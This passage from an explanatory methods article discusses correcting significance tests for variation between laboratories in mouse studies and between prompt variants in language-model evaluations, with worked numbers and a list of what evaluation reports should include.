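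| Rule applied to the original study | Non-replicable results declared significant | Replicable results declared significant |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test, p < 0.05 | 59 of 99 (60%) | 46 of 53 (87%) |
| Usual test, p < 0.005 | 24 of 99 (24%) | 38 of 53 (72%) |
| Corrected test, p < 0.05 | 12 of 99 (12%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |

The correction removed 47 non-replicable findings, but also 11 replicable ones. Compared with lowering the p-value threshold, it removed more non-replicable findings and slightly more replicable ones. This makes sense because the correction is stricter for measures that vary more between laboratories, while a lower threshold is the same for body weight and distance travelled.

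The figure of 12 per cent is probably optimistic, because data from the same three laboratories were used both to estimate γ and to decide which results were replicable. The researchers therefore also estimated γ from a separate international project, which had data for 92 of the comparisons. With this estimate, the share of non-replicable results declared significant fell from 51 to 24 per cent, while the share of replicable results declared significant fell only from 91 to 88 per cent. The laboratories in that project coordinated their protocols closely, so its γ may be too small for laboratories that work independently.

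The label "non-replicable" also depends on a statistical test, and a test across three laboratories has little power. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 99 differences may be real but too small for the test to confirm. The results for drug effects were too few to judge the correction. Of 13 replicable drug effects, the usual test detected three and the corrected test detected one.

Researchers can apply the method through a public tool. *Mouse phenome database* describes how users enter their own data and choose comparable studies from the archive to supply the estimate.

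The same idea can help readers judge a published result that rests on one prompt. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 8 points with a standard error of 2.0. If s were 6 points, the standard error for prompts in general would be 6.3, and the result would no longer be significant. Readers without a good estimate of s can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the result, about 3.5 points in this case. If similar studies with many prompts usually find more variation than that, the paper's general claim is weak. However, taking s from other studies is riskier for prompts than for body weight, because the effect of a format can differ greatly between tasks and models.

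### Estimating the variance from few variants or sites

The formula treats s as known, but a pilot only estimates it. In the 20-variant example, the 95 per cent interval for s runs from 0 to about 13 points, because most of the observed variation between variants is trial noise. With 200 trials per variant in each condition instead of 50, the interval would run from about 3.5 to 10 points. Anand's estimate of the variance between systems was similarly imprecise, with a resampling interval wider than the estimate.

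When the estimate of s² is zero or negative, software usually reports zero. This result means the experiment couldn't distinguish the variation across protocols from noise, so the researcher shouldn't remove the term and return to the smaller error bar.

The interval for the average effect also has to allow for error in the estimated spread. With 20 independent variants, the researcher multiplies the standard error by 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96. The multiplier is 2.78 for five variants, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. If the 20 variants provide only as much information as five independent ones, the interval extends about 9 points either side of the estimate instead of 5.

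With only two or three variants or laboratories, it is usually better to report each result separately and limit the conclusion to those tested. A researcher who still wants to generalise can take s from a larger study, as the mouse researchers did, and repeat the calculation with a smaller and a larger value.

### What to report

Few papers give readers enough information to make these calculations. Anand examined 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation was run more than once. The table lists what a report on the 20-variant experiment should contain, with invented results that fit the earlier figures.

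| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Average effect, with the variation its interval covers | 8 points (95% interval 3 to 13), covering trials and variants but not plans |
| Spread of the true effect across variants, s | 6 points (0 to 13) |
| Likely effect under one new variant | Between −6 and 22 points |
| Approval rates under different variants | 15 to 45 per cent |
| Source of the interaction | No single facet accounts for most of it |
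| Sign reversals | 5 of 20 observed, about 2 expected to be real |
| The variants | Full text, with the result and number of trials for each |

The third row shows what effect readers can expect with a prompt of their own. The average effect is clearly positive, but the effect under a new variant could well be negative.

Sampling error alone can make some wordings appear to reverse the effect. If the true effect were 8 points under all 20 variants, about four would still show a negative difference with 50 trials per condition. If the true effects instead averaged 8 points with s at 6 points, about five would show a negative difference, though the true effect would be negative in only about two. Before claiming that a wording reverses the effect, researchers should test it again with new trials. Using 1,000 trials per condition would reduce the standard error for that variant to 2 points.

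Reliability coefficients should be reported with the underlying variances, because they depend partly on how much the scored material varies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports a coefficient of 0.5223 from a judge's marks and 0.5231 from marks known to be free of error, although the judge had made mistakes in 4.72 per cent of its decisions. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only the set of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A spread in percentage points is easier to interpret, and other researchers can use it directly in the formula when planning the next experiment.
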